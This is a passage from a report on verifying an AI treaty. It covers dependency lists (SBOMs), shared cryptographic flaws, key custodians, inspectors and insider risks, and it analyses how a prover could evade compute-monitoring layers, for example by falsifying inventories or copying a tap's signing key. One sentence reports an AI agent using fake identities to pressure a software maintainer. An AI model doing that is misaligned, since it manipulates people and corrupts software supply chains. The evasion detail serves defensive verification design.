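The inventory is a single point of failure, even though each layer's own equipment still works. The designer could fix this by putting a power sensor on the building's main supply, where undeclared chips would add to the measured power. To hide the run, the prover would then have to both falsify the inventory and defeat the sensor.

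But the sensor would have to be accurate. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1 per cent of that capacity went unaccounted for, it would take roughly 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. A sensor with a 2 per cent margin of error could miss a load that small.

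The sensor might also depend on a declaration in a less obvious way. To work out from the sensor's reading how many chips are running, the verifier needs to know how much power each one draws. If the prover declared 800 watts when the true figure was 700, the error across 10,000 chips would be 1 megawatt, enough to run about 1,400 more. In terms of the RATS architecture, the prover would be supplying the reference values for its own evidence. The verifier could remove this dependency by measuring some of the chips itself.

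The verifier could also compare the inventory with the chip maker's sales records, which would make it harder for the prover to leave chips out. But the inventory check and the attestations would then rely on the same company. If NVIDIA were corrupt or pressured by its government, it could certify false keys and remove real chips from its records. If the prover left those chips out of its inventory too, the sensor on the main supply would be the only layer that could still detect the run.

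## Software and hardware bills of materials

An analyst has to know what each device contains to merge the right nodes in a trust-dependency graph. A bill of materials lists a product's components. Separate kinds cover software (SBOM), hardware (HBOM) and cryptography. If the same component appears on the lists for two verification devices, those devices may fail together.

### What a software list records

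Most programs contain packages that other people wrote, and those packages often contain others. The packages a program uses directly are its top-level dependencies, and the ones further down are its transitive dependencies. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example entry from the software bill of materials (SBOM) for a program called deepface. The entry lists a package's name (facenet-pytorch), version (2.5.3), author, licence and a standard identifier that a computer can look up.

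In May 2021 a US executive order told the Department of Commerce to define the least that an SBOM should contain. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, led the work. NTIA's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) sets out seven fields:

- the supplier of the component
- the component's name
- its version
- any other unique identifiers
- its dependency relationship, meaning which software includes it
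- the author of the list
- the date and time of the list

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies replaced these rules with the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. It has 17 fields, eight describing the component and nine describing the list itself. The new fields include a hash of the component and the list author's digital signature.

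The 2021 rules accepted a list of only top-level dependencies, so two devices could share a package that appeared on neither list. The 2026 rules call for every component to be listed, including indirect dependencies. They also require authors to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. The term "component producer" replaces "supplier", which had caused confusion about companies that only distribute software. Naming the producer helps more in finding shared dependencies, because two devices can contain the same package from different distributors.

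Two formats are widely used: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software-security foundation. People and computers can read both.

### Hardware and cryptography

CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) offers a voluntary format for listing a product's physical parts. For a chip, it has fields for the supplier, the factory that made it, and the company and site that assembled and tested it. If a product contains an assembly of smaller parts, the assembly gets its own list. The framework includes finding "commonalities/single-points-of-failure" among the uses of these lists. For example, an analyst could discover that two chip makers use the same test site. The framework records who provided a component's firmware but does not cover the firmware's origins in any detail.

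A cryptographic bill of materials lists the algorithms, keys and certificates that a product uses. It should identify each key without revealing the secret half, for example by a hash of the public half. If three teams used the same signing key under different names, a cryptographic list for each device would reveal the overlap, because the same hash would appear three times. The lists could also show that three different keys all depend on certificates from one authority. CISA cites guidelines from India's computer emergency response team that cover cryptographic bills of materials as well as software and hardware ones.

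### Who has to provide a list

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. According to *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026), this requirement does not apply until December 2027.

The US minimum elements of 2021 and 2026 both state that they create no new requirements, so a supplier's obligation has to come from elsewhere, such as a contract. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) gives the example of Golden Dome, a US missile-defence programme. Companies that want to work on it will need component-level lists from throughout their supply chains.

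None of these rules would give a foreign verifier the right to see a list, so an AI agreement would have to grant that right and specify what the list must contain. The agencies behind the 2026 rules come from 14 countries, not including China.

### Finding a part that several layers share

The analyst can search for shared components in four steps:

1. Obtain software, hardware and cryptographic lists for every device.
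2. Normalise the entries, so that each component and company has one name and versions follow one style.
3. Intersect the lists to find components that appear on more than one.
4. Rank the shared components by the number of verification layers that contain them.

Normalising names is the hard part. CISA gives examples of one product with two names, such as Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, which is also part SM8350, and a Cerent part that got a new Cisco number after Cisco bought the company. Company names vary too, as with "ASE" and "Advanced Semiconductor Engineering". Sometimes one name covers several products. "Samsung DDR4 64GB Memory" could refer to any of 21 part numbers, so two devices that both list it may contain different parts.

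Suppose a verifier has lists for an attestation chip, a network tap and a power meter. All the names in this example are invented. A search for identical entries finds nothing in common. The analyst then notices that "ChipSeal 2.3" in the chip has the same hash as "Tarn Crypto 2.3.0" in the tap, because the chip's maker renamed the file without changing it. The meter contains "MeterLock 8", whose hash is different. But MeterLock has an SBOM of its own, and this lists Tarn Crypto 2.3 as a dependency. Company records show that two differently named test suppliers are the same firm. The results are as follows:

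| Component | Attestation chip | Network tap | Power meter | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Crypto 2.3 | ChipSeal 2.3 | Tarn Crypto 2.3.0 | MeterLock 8 | 3 |
| Northgate test site | Northgate Ltd | NG Technology | None | 2 |
| RT-40 clock | None | RT-40 | RT40 | 2 |
| Corvid operating system | None | Corvid 6 | None | 1 |

The ranking shows where to look first, but the analyst still has to find out how each device uses the component. If all three devices sign their reports with Tarn Crypto, a flaw that let someone forge signatures would defeat all three layers, even if each device had its own key. Flaws in real cryptographic libraries have affected many products at once in this way. If the meter used the library only to check for software updates, the same flaw might not affect its readings.

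The analyst also has to decide how closely two entries must match. If the meter had contained version 2.1 of Tarn Crypto, a search for the exact version would have counted only two layers, even though many flaws persist from one version to the next. A search by package name would have counted the meter too. A search by producer would also find unrelated packages that the same company maintains. It makes sense to run all three searches.

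### How accurate the lists are

Developers usually create SBOMs with automatic tools. Prado and colleagues tested three of these tools on 2,050 projects written in JavaScript and 1,276 written in Rust. They compared the tools' output with each project's lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package that an installation uses. The table shows the average share of those packages that each tool found.

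| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low mostly because Syft and Trivy are designed to leave out packages that programmers use only during development, though neither leaves them out consistently. Syft omitted them from a project using one package manager but included them in projects using two others. Prado and colleagues want these packages listed because attackers have targeted them. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists.

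The tools also gave different names to the same package. In one project, cdxgen and Trivy reported the alias "react-dom", while Syft reported the package's real name, "@hot-loader/react-dom". An analyst could miss a match just because two device makers used different tools.

None of the three tools filled in the supplier field for any component. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a study of 10,000 projects in ten languages. None of the SBOMs it examined from the code-hosting site GitHub fully met the 2021 requirements, because supplier information was missing. Searching by producer would therefore require another source for this information.

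Wang and colleagues found much less agreement. They ran six tools on 3,287 C/C++, Java and Python projects, first in October 2024 and again with the tools' October 2025 versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs. In the first round, average agreement between the tools' package lists for a project was between 7.84 and 12.77 per cent, depending on the language. A year later the main problems remained, and the tools' results often differed from those of their own earlier versions.

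Two tools can have low agreement even when all their entries are correct. If one lists 100 packages and the other lists only ten of them, they agree on 10 per cent of the total. For the intersection method, however, omissions are more serious than wrong entries, because a missing entry can hide a shared component.

*A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) points out that some omissions occur because the tools rely on records from package managers. The tools can therefore miss manually installed software. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 packaged applications on DockerHub, 51 per cent of which contained at least one manually installed package. Prominent tools missed between 30 and 70 per cent of these installations.

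CISA says recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate" because the technology has improved since 2021, but the studies do not support this for lists that tools generate from source code. A monitoring device's list could be more accurate than those in the studies, because the device's software should be small and change rarely. NTIA also recommends making the list when the developer builds the software, since the build captures details that the source code does not.

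The effect of omissions depends on how the analyst searches. Suppose that three devices share a library and each device's bill of materials independently has a 10 per cent chance of omitting it. The library appears on all three lists with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, but on at least two with probability 0.97. If the chance of omission is 50 per cent, these probabilities fall to 0.125 and 0.5. An analyst should therefore investigate any part that appears on two or more lists.

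If the same tool made all three lists and cannot recognise the library, it will leave the library off every list, and the analyst will see no overlap. Running several tools on each device and combining their results reduces this risk, provided the analyst normalises the names first.

### What the lists leave out

A bill of materials lists components but does not show whether they are sound. In 2024, for example, an accurate SBOM could have listed the backdoored version of XZ Utils, a compression tool, without revealing the back door.

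A list also ends where a supplier refuses to disclose more. Under the 2026 rules, the author should mark withheld information, and the recipient may treat a list that lacks essential data as incomplete. For a verification device, an analyst could draw each withheld part as a node of unknown origin. If two layers each had such a node, the analyst could not rule out that the two parts were the same.

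Other shared dependencies are not on the lists because the formats have no fields for them. The SBOM fields omit factories. The HBOM framework includes factories but has no field for chip-design software or for circuit designs licensed from other firms. Neither format covers staff, so the lists would not show if the same consultant had written the firmware for a tap and a power meter with no components in common.

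A bill of materials is a declaration by its author. The author's signature shows who wrote the list and that nobody has changed it since, but the author may have left something out, by mistake or on purpose. The 2026 rules treat checks of accuracy and completeness as out of scope, though CISA suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to detect unlisted components. The 2023 hardware framework leaves verifying HBOMs to future work. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, reports that attackers may be able to manipulate the output of some SBOM generators, so even an honest supplier could issue a false list.

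The two sides could test a hardware list when they take apart a random sample of devices, as Baker and colleagues propose. This would reveal an extra chip on a circuit board more easily than a hidden change inside a listed chip.

### Keeping the lists secret

A supplier may object that a bill of materials would help attackers. When a flaw in a library becomes public, anyone with the bills can see which devices contain it. The ranked list of components that the layers share is even more sensitive, because it shows which components would affect the most layers if they failed.

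One reply is to restrict access. NTIA accepts that some suppliers will want to show their lists only to particular customers, and asks them to set the terms in advance. The 2026 rules allow similar limits, as long as authorised recipients can use the data in their security tools. For hardware, CISA leaves open whether lists should be public and what rights customers have to see them. Restricted access would be less useful between rival states, since the verifier may be the party the supplier fears most. The problem would be smaller for devices with the open designs Baker and colleagues recommend, because both sides would already know what was in them.

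Another option is to exchange hashes of the entries instead of the names. Matching hashes would show that two devices share a component without directly revealing which one. However, the names and versions of public packages are not secret, so a recipient could hash millions of them and look for matches. The suppliers could prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash and keeping it from whoever does the comparison. Names also can't be normalised after hashing, because "Tarn Crypto 2.3" and "Tarn Crypto 2.3.0" produce unrelated hashes. The suppliers would have to agree on names beforehand, and a supplier could still hide an overlap by changing one character.

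A third party could instead receive the full lists, normalise them and report only the overlaps. This would deal with the naming problem, but the third party would hold the lists for every layer. If it leaked them, an attacker would learn about all the devices at once. A corrupt third party could also conceal a shared component from both sides.

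## Cryptographic flaws that reach many layers at once

In the earlier example of three verification layers, giving each device its own signing key made a missed run much less likely. That gain disappears if the same faulty software generated all three keys, because a prover who knew about the fault might be able to work them all out.

Cryptography is the support that layers are most likely to share without anyone noticing. Almost all the evidence starts on the prover's territory, so every layer needs a way to protect it:

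- Chips sign their attestations.
- The prover commits to its records by handing over their hashes.
- Devices seal stored records, so that only a device running approved software can open them.
- Devices check the signature on a firmware update before they install it.
- Secure links carry reports from taps and sensors, and could also carry messages from whistleblowers.

These five functions look unrelated on a design diagram, but they may all use the same algorithm, from the same library, on the same model of chip. Engineers have good reasons to reuse cryptography, since new code is easy to get wrong and a formal evaluation can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. A failure may go unnoticed for years because a forged signature passes the same check as a real one.

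### Debian's random-number generator

In 2006 the maintainers of Debian, a free operating system, changed their copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL in a way that made its random-number generator predictable. Outsiders could then guess keys that Debian computers had created. Luciano Bello discovered the flaw, and Weimer (2008) announced it in May 2008 in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*.

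A day later, Weimer's *New openssh packages fix predictable randomness* extended the warning to keys for OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Systems based on Debian, such as Ubuntu, had the same fault. Launchpad's *Predictable random number generator in openssl* quotes a warning that unrelated systems could also be at risk if someone had imported weak keys into them. Installing the corrected library did not repair existing keys, so users had to create new ones.

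A dependency map that listed only "OpenSSL" and its producer would have shown how widespread the library was, but not which copies were Debian's altered version. An analyst would have needed the distributor's name or a hash of the component to identify those. Tracing the imported keys would also have required a record of where each key was made, which a list of the software now on a device does not include.

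### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure chips, supplied a library that generated keys for RSA, a widely used signature and encryption algorithm. An RSA key is built from two large prime numbers that nobody should be able to predict. Infineon's library generated primes that followed a pattern, probably to save time. For a 512-bit key, it chose each prime from about 2⁹⁹ possibilities instead of 2²⁵⁶.

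Nemec, Sys and colleagues published this flaw, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). They found the pattern by studying keys, without seeing the library's code. The library had been in use since at least 2012, and they estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Breaking a 2048-bit key, the most common length, would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, which a state could easily afford.

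The affected products included trusted platform modules, chips that attest to the software a computer has started. Ten of the 41 laptop models that the researchers examined had a module that produced weak keys. Anyone who broke such a module's keys could forge its attestations and open its sealed data. In a verification regime, this one flaw would have undermined both attestation and sealed storage, which a designer might have counted as separate safeguards.

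Estonia issues identity cards that citizens use to sign documents and vote online. The researchers found weak keys for 55 per cent of a random sample of 130,152 citizens. All 4,414 keys sampled from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were weak, but none of the 30,471 sampled from the country's phone-based identity service were. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the government blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new certificates, and officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

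In June 2017, an Austrian health-service provider notified EU governments that two card products were affected. The security certificates of those products led to two Infineon chips, and more than a hundred other certified products referred to the same chips. Estonia's card was not among them because it contained a different chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections. It could have known sooner from a map of library versions, since a map of chips would have missed the connection.

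### EUCLEAK

Seven years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a flaw in another part of Infineon's cryptographic library, the code that creates signatures with the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA. One step's duration depended slightly on secret values, so someone with the right equipment and a few minutes' access to the chip could record enough data to recover the signing key. Nobody had reported the flaw in 14 years.

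Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a popular login device, and on a smartcard. He found strong signs of the same weakness in two other Infineon products, and suspects that it affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but developed a fix. Swissbit acknowledged in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* that the flaw also affected its login devices. Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the security firm NCC Group has since reproduced the attack.

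Roche advises YubiKey owners to keep using their devices, since the attack requires physical access. A prover would have that access to the monitoring devices in its buildings. If it copied a network tap's signing key, it could replace the tap with a device that signed any data the prover chose.

In this case, a map of chips would have flagged too many products as vulnerable. Large smartcard makers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own cryptographic libraries, so some of their products could use Infineon chips without having this flaw. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, also switched to its own library in May 2024, but owners cannot update devices they already have.

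### Test keys in finished products

Secure boot on an ordinary computer depends on a platform key, and whoever holds its private half can change the list of approved software. Firmware suppliers gave computer makers sample keys for testing and expected them to substitute their own. Binarly's *PKfail* revealed in 2024 that many makers had not, so products from competing companies shared the same key.

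Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 products with test keys. Some of the keys were labelled "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST". Binarly says the problem had lasted more than a decade. The private half of one key had leaked online. When Binarly (2024) invited people to submit firmware for checking, 791 of 10,095 files contained an untrusted key. These included firmware for servers, cash machines and voting machines. The sample was self-selected, so the 8 per cent rate may not hold for computers in general.

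This would have been the easiest of the four problems to map. Cryptographic bills of materials would have shown the same key hash in product after product, and anyone who read the key's label would have known it was a test key.

### Certificates as a shared dependency

Some of the products affected by ROCA and EUCLEAK had the highest security ratings on the market. Many were certified under the Common Criteria, an international standard that independent laboratories use to evaluate security products. Infineon's chips and the vulnerable part of its library went through about 80 high-level evaluations without anyone reporting the EUCLEAK flaw.

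Eighty evaluations are strong evidence only if they were independent. If each had independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would have been less than 2 per cent. Either the chance per evaluation was much smaller, or the evaluators shared a blind spot. Laboratories can also reuse the results of earlier evaluations, so several certificates may rest on one examination.

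In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) built what amounts to a dependency map of this system. They took the public documents of 5,394 certified products and drew an arrow wherever one product's documents cited another's certificate. A machine-learning program then sorted the citations into those that indicated a reused component and those that only named an earlier version of the product. About 10 per cent of its labels were wrong.

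The ten components with the greatest reach supported 23 per cent of all smartcards with valid certificates in November 2023. The component with the most dependants, cited directly or indirectly by 77 products, was an Infineon chip with the library that contained the ROCA flaw. Components with greater reach also tended to have higher assurance ratings, although the correlation was weak (0.23). Designers prefer to build on highly rated chips, so a treaty that required the highest rating for every monitoring device could push all the suppliers towards the same few chips.

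Janovsky and colleagues also see benefits in this network, because laboratories can examine each component separately and the citations help people trace a flaw's effects. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* provides the graph as a public interactive tool, with a warning that it may contain errors. A treaty analyst could use it to check whether the certified chips in two devices have a common ancestor.

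The analyst would also have to check what each certificate covers. One certified network camera was evaluated on the assumption that its network connection was secure. A certificate for a network tap might leave out physical attacks by the prover. Some schemes require a new underlying evaluation every 18 months. Even so, 23 per cent of the component certificates cited in German smartcard evaluations were older than that, compared with 1 per cent in Dutch ones.

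Nemec and colleagues add that the scoring system rewards secrecy by giving a product points if its design would be hard for attackers to obtain. Secrecy kept outside researchers from examining Infineon's code while the number of vulnerable devices grew. This supports Baker and colleagues' recommendation of open designs for monitoring devices.

### Five levels of sharing

Layers can share cryptography at several levels, and a remedy at one level may do nothing about another.

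| Level | What layers might share | Example | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical assumption | The belief that a certain problem is too hard to solve | None of the four cases | Hybrid post-quantum signatures | Much larger signatures |
| Algorithm | ECDSA | None of the four cases | Require a second algorithm | More code and a second set of keys |
| Implementation | A cryptographic library | EUCLEAK | Use different libraries in different layers | More code for both sides to inspect |
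| Key generation | A generator, or a copied key | Debian, ROCA, PKfail | Separate keys from separate generators | More secrets to protect and replace |
| Certificate authority | The company that vouches for keys | NVIDIA's attestation system | Require certificates from two authorities | Either authority can stop the reports |

All four cases came from mistakes in implementation or key handling, while the mathematics behind RSA and ECDSA remained sound. A designer who worries only about future code-breaking would not be guarding against these mistakes.

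Giving each device its own key would have prevented the sharing in PKfail, but it did not protect cards against ROCA, because the same library generated all their keys. Nemec and colleagues propose that two or more independent implementations generate a key together. In one scheme they cite, a card's manufacturer and its owner each create half of a 4,096-bit key. A prover and a verifier could do the same for a monitoring device, so neither would have to trust the other's generator. However, joint generation requires changes to existing protocols, and the versions that resist active cheating are too slow for small chips.

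A second implementation helps most when different layers use different ones. If a single device ran two libraries with the same secret key, a leak from either would expose the key. Even across layers, diversity has a price. Suppose that one shared, carefully inspected library has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, while three separate libraries, each with less scrutiny, have a 10 per cent chance each:

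| Outcome | One shared library | Three separate libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws affect all three layers | 2% | 0.1% |
| A flaw affects at least one layer | 2% | 27% |

Using three libraries instead of one therefore protects better against missed violations but worse against leaks of the prover's secrets. Separate libraries may also be less independent than they look. Nemec and colleagues found 15 keys, mostly linked to industrial control systems, that had the ROCA pattern but seemed to come from a different implementation.

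A second algorithm helps only if the verifier requires both signatures to be valid, because otherwise the prover needs to break only the weaker algorithm. The two algorithms should also depend on different mathematical problems. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both RSA and ECDSA, so a hybrid signature combines a conventional algorithm with one designed to resist such computers. A typical ECDSA signature is 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, is 2,420 bytes. A tap that signed a million records a day would produce about 2.5 gigabytes of hybrid signatures instead of 64 megabytes of ECDSA signatures. A hybrid would not have helped Debian's users if both keys had come from the same predictable generator.

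All these measures are easier to adopt before a device leaves the factory. Infineon often stored its library in memory that nobody could rewrite, and products with corrected software may need a new evaluation. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified in Germany apparently needed one. For PKfail, makers could issue new platform keys, but Binarly warned that owners should assume affected devices were compromised and also check the lists of approved software. Some other startup keys cannot be replaced. Binarly (2025) explains that devices remain vulnerable to a years-old leak of Intel's Boot Guard keys because the manufacturer fixed a hash in the hardware.

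Monitoring devices meant to last as long as a treaty would need a way to replace their algorithms and keys. But whoever can authorise a replacement can also install a weak algorithm or a key they know on every device at once. Requiring signatures from both the prover and the verifier would prevent either from doing this alone, although either could then block an urgent repair.

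## People and suppliers as single points of failure

Requiring two signatures to replace a monitoring device's keys shifts the risk from the device to the people who can sign. A verification regime depends in a similar way on its inspectors, its vendors' staff and the people who maintain its software. The usual safeguard is to split a sensitive task so that nobody can do it alone, but the people who split it may have the same employer, supplier or source of information.

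### Key custodians

The internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has a well-documented procedure for splitting custody of its root key. Computers that check the system's signatures all trust this one key, so anyone with a complete copy could vouch for false addresses. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its affiliate PTI, which publishes the rules under the name IANA.

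Staff and outside volunteers use the key at ceremonies, usually four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. They sign the working keys with which another company, Verisign, signs the list of top-level domains for the next three months. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people from four roles to get through three barriers:

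| Barrier | People needed | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness | ICANN or PTI |
| Safes | One controller from each of two pairs | ICANN or PTI |
| Signing device | Three of seven crypto officers | Independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign |

Seven more outsiders hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can rebuild it. Nobody may hold two trusted roles or have access to both the root key and Verisign's keys.

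IANA puts the chance of finding a group willing to collude at less than one in a million if 5 per cent of the trusted people are dishonest. This assumes that each person becomes dishonest independently of the others. If a government ordered ICANN to cooperate and all four ICANN people obeyed, only the seven officers could still refuse. At the same rate of dishonesty, the chance that at least three of those officers would collude is about 1 in 270.

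The officers also have less control than the threshold implies. Each has a metal key to a safe deposit box inside ICANN's facility, and the card that activates the signing device stays in the box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN for every smartcard and publishes it, so the PIN adds no protection.

Two events in 2020 tested these arrangements. In February a safe would not open, and staff worried that the officers would have to fly home before a locksmith could open it (IANA, 2020). The ceremony took place four days late. For the April ceremony, during the pandemic, four of the outsiders sent their box keys to staff who would act for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* (2020), different staff members received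 the keys separately, and only seven people would be in the room while everyone else followed online. They would also sign nine months of material instead of three, to avoid another ceremony that year.

The mailing-list discussion *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* describes a disaster procedure ICANN already had for holding a ceremony with only its own staff. The outsiders therefore make it hard for ICANN to misuse the key unnoticed, but they may not be able to prevent misuse. A treaty verifier that wanted a veto would need to keep part of the key itself, away from the prover's site. The verifier could then also stop all signing by withholding or losing that part.

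ICANN keeps the key at two sites, in Virginia and California, each with its own seven officers and spare equipment, so a fire at one would not stop the ceremonies. But both sites are in the United States, ICANN runs both, and only its trusted staff may carry key material between them. The sites also use the same model of signing device, which proved the more immediate problem.

### The key change of October 2026

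In April 2023 ICANN learned that the maker of its signing devices was leaving the business. IANA's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that these were the only viable devices with the highest security rating when ICANN chose them. The devices could not export ICANN's signing key to another maker's device, so changing suppliers meant creating a new key. Every computer that checks ICANN's signatures would then have to start trusting the new key.

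ICANN generated a new key on the old devices in April 2023 and abandoned it. A year later it generated another on devices from Thales, and in January 2025 it began publishing that key so that computers could obtain it. The switch took place on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October announcement that the switch had gone as planned. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

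Three and a half years passed between the supplier's notice and the switch. Part of that delay was planned, since IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* recommends publishing each new key about two years early, which also provides a standby key for emergencies. A treaty body could also publish its keys early, but it would have to start before it knew a supplier was in trouble.

The change did not remove the dependence on one supplier. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that Verisign was moving its own keys from the same discontinued model to a Thales product. The rules separate the people who control the two sets of keys, but a single manufacturer still supplies the hardware for both sets, as was the case before the change.

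*Root Zone KSK Rollover and HSM Update* (Mitchell, 2023) described ICANN's purchase of spare devices, and a subscriber to the mailing list asked whether ICANN could buy from several vendors instead. IANA later found two suitable products, from Thales and Utimaco, and chose the Thales device partly for its built-in display. Using both would have been difficult because the Thales device backs up its keys only to other Thales devices. The new system also uses the same authorisation credentials at both sites, whereas the old one used different sets. IANA accepts this because each officer's box key still works at only one site.

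The Thales devices had a lower security rating than the old ones. IANA thought the main feature they lacked was a circuit that detects tampering and erases the key even when the device is switched off. Such a circuit needs constant power, and IANA notes that relying on long-life batteries can create a single point of failure. A dead battery could destroy the key even if nobody had tampered with the device.

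### Inspectors

An inspector working alone could ignore a violation in return for a bribe, steal a secret or invent a discrepancy. A two-person rule requires a second person to be present and to agree. Under US rules for handling nuclear weapons, each person must also know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A second inspector who doesn't understand the equipment adds little protection.

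A rule that requires two inspectors to agree has to specify which decisions it covers. Requiring both to sign a finding of compliance lets one honest inspector block a false finding, but requiring both to sign a report of a suspected violation lets one corrupt inspector suppress it. Allowing either inspector to report a suspicion alone prevents that suppression, but also lets a dishonest inspector make a false accusation.

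Suppose each of two inspectors has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bribe to overlook a violation. If they decide independently, there is a 0.25 per cent chance that both will accept. But if both work for an agency that has a 2 per cent chance of ordering them to keep quiet, the chance that both stay silent rises to about 2.2 per cent. One proposed design uses mixed teams, so that the inspectors do not answer to the same government.

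As with monitoring devices, adding a second inspector makes a leak more likely. A colleague's presence may deter theft during the visit, but it cannot stop an inspector from later repeating what they remember.

Even inspectors from rival states may depend on the same list of buildings, the same measuring instrument or an interpreter the prover supplied. If the interpreter mistranslates an engineer's answer, the inspectors may all honestly sign the same wrong report.

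### Vendor staff

A device maker's employee could insert a flaw before the device reaches either side. Manufacturers can require a second engineer to approve each design change, which protects against a rogue employee but not against the company itself.

Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought it in 1970. The agencies had the machines weakened so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018.

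Many Crypto AG customers had presumably seen a supplier in a neutral country as a safeguard. A dependency map that correctly listed the company, its factory and every component could still have missed the risk, because a foundation in Liechtenstein concealed the owners. Rival states that bought the machines to keep secrets from each other were relying on the same two agencies. An analyst therefore needs to trace who owns a supplier as well as what it makes, and to include an unknown node for any owner who cannot be identified.

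Interviewing the staff might not have helped, since most of them did not know who owned the firm. Some engineers, however, became suspicious of the designs. Open designs would give outsiders the same chance to notice something suspicious, as long as the two sides also check that the delivered machines match the designs.

A service supplier can create a shared dependency without bad intent. In 2026 Meta blamed a breach during testing on a misconfiguration by its partner Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI models. Google's incident also occurred in an Irregular test. Meta's explanation is one party's account, and sharing a contractor does not prove that both incidents had the same cause. But if a treaty counted tests at two companies as independent evidence, and one contractor had set up both, an error in its standard configuration could invalidate both tests. Hiring a second contractor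 would reduce this risk only if the second did not copy the first one's setup.

### Software maintainers

A maintainer decides which changes enter a program and publishes new versions. A small open-source project may have only one unpaid maintainer, even if thousands of products include the program.

XZ Utils, a compression tool, was such a project. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute. Other accounts, widely suspected of being fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish releases. A release in February 2024 contained a back door that could have given its author control of many servers. A bill of materials would not have revealed it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it the following month because logins on a computer he was testing had become slightly slow. By then it had reached mainly test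 versions of Linux.

Requiring two maintainers to approve each release would have offered limited protection in the XZ case, because the attacker had become the second maintainer. One person with two accounts could also satisfy such a rule. A verifier could instead require approval from people whose identities it has checked, and have two teams build the software separately from the public source code. Part of the XZ back door was in the release package but not in the public source, so comparing the package with the source could have exposed that part. Both teams would still depend on the public source containing no malicious code.

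AI may make this kind of pressure easier to apply. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer. The maintainer refused, so the report is evidence that an agent can attempt the tactic but doesn't show that it works. However, the attempt failed because of one person's judgement, and an attacker who can easily create fake identities could try many maintainers.

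### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers. If only a few people know about a violation, all three may depend on them. Baker and colleagues say whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie. An intelligence agency looking for an informant would try to recruit from the same group.

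The layers are not identical. Someone too loyal to report a violation may still be a poor liar, and intercepted messages or a cyber operation may expose people who would never talk. An invented example gives a sense of how much these differences matter. Suppose each layer would miss a violation half the time, so that three independent layers would all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. Now add a 30 per cent chance that the violator has confined the secret to a few loyal people who lie well:

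- If this defeats all three layers, they miss the violation about 39 per cent of the time.
- If intelligence can still detect it half the time by technical means, the figure is about 24 per cent.

Two independent layers would miss it 25 per cent of the time. With technical intelligence, the three layers are therefore about as effective as two independent ones, and without it they are less effective.

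The counterargument is that a large AI project cannot keep its secret to a few people. If everyone on GPT-4's list of 287 contributors or Gemini's list of 1,254 knew about a violation, even a small chance that each would report it could add up, as this table shows for two assumed rates:

| People who know | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
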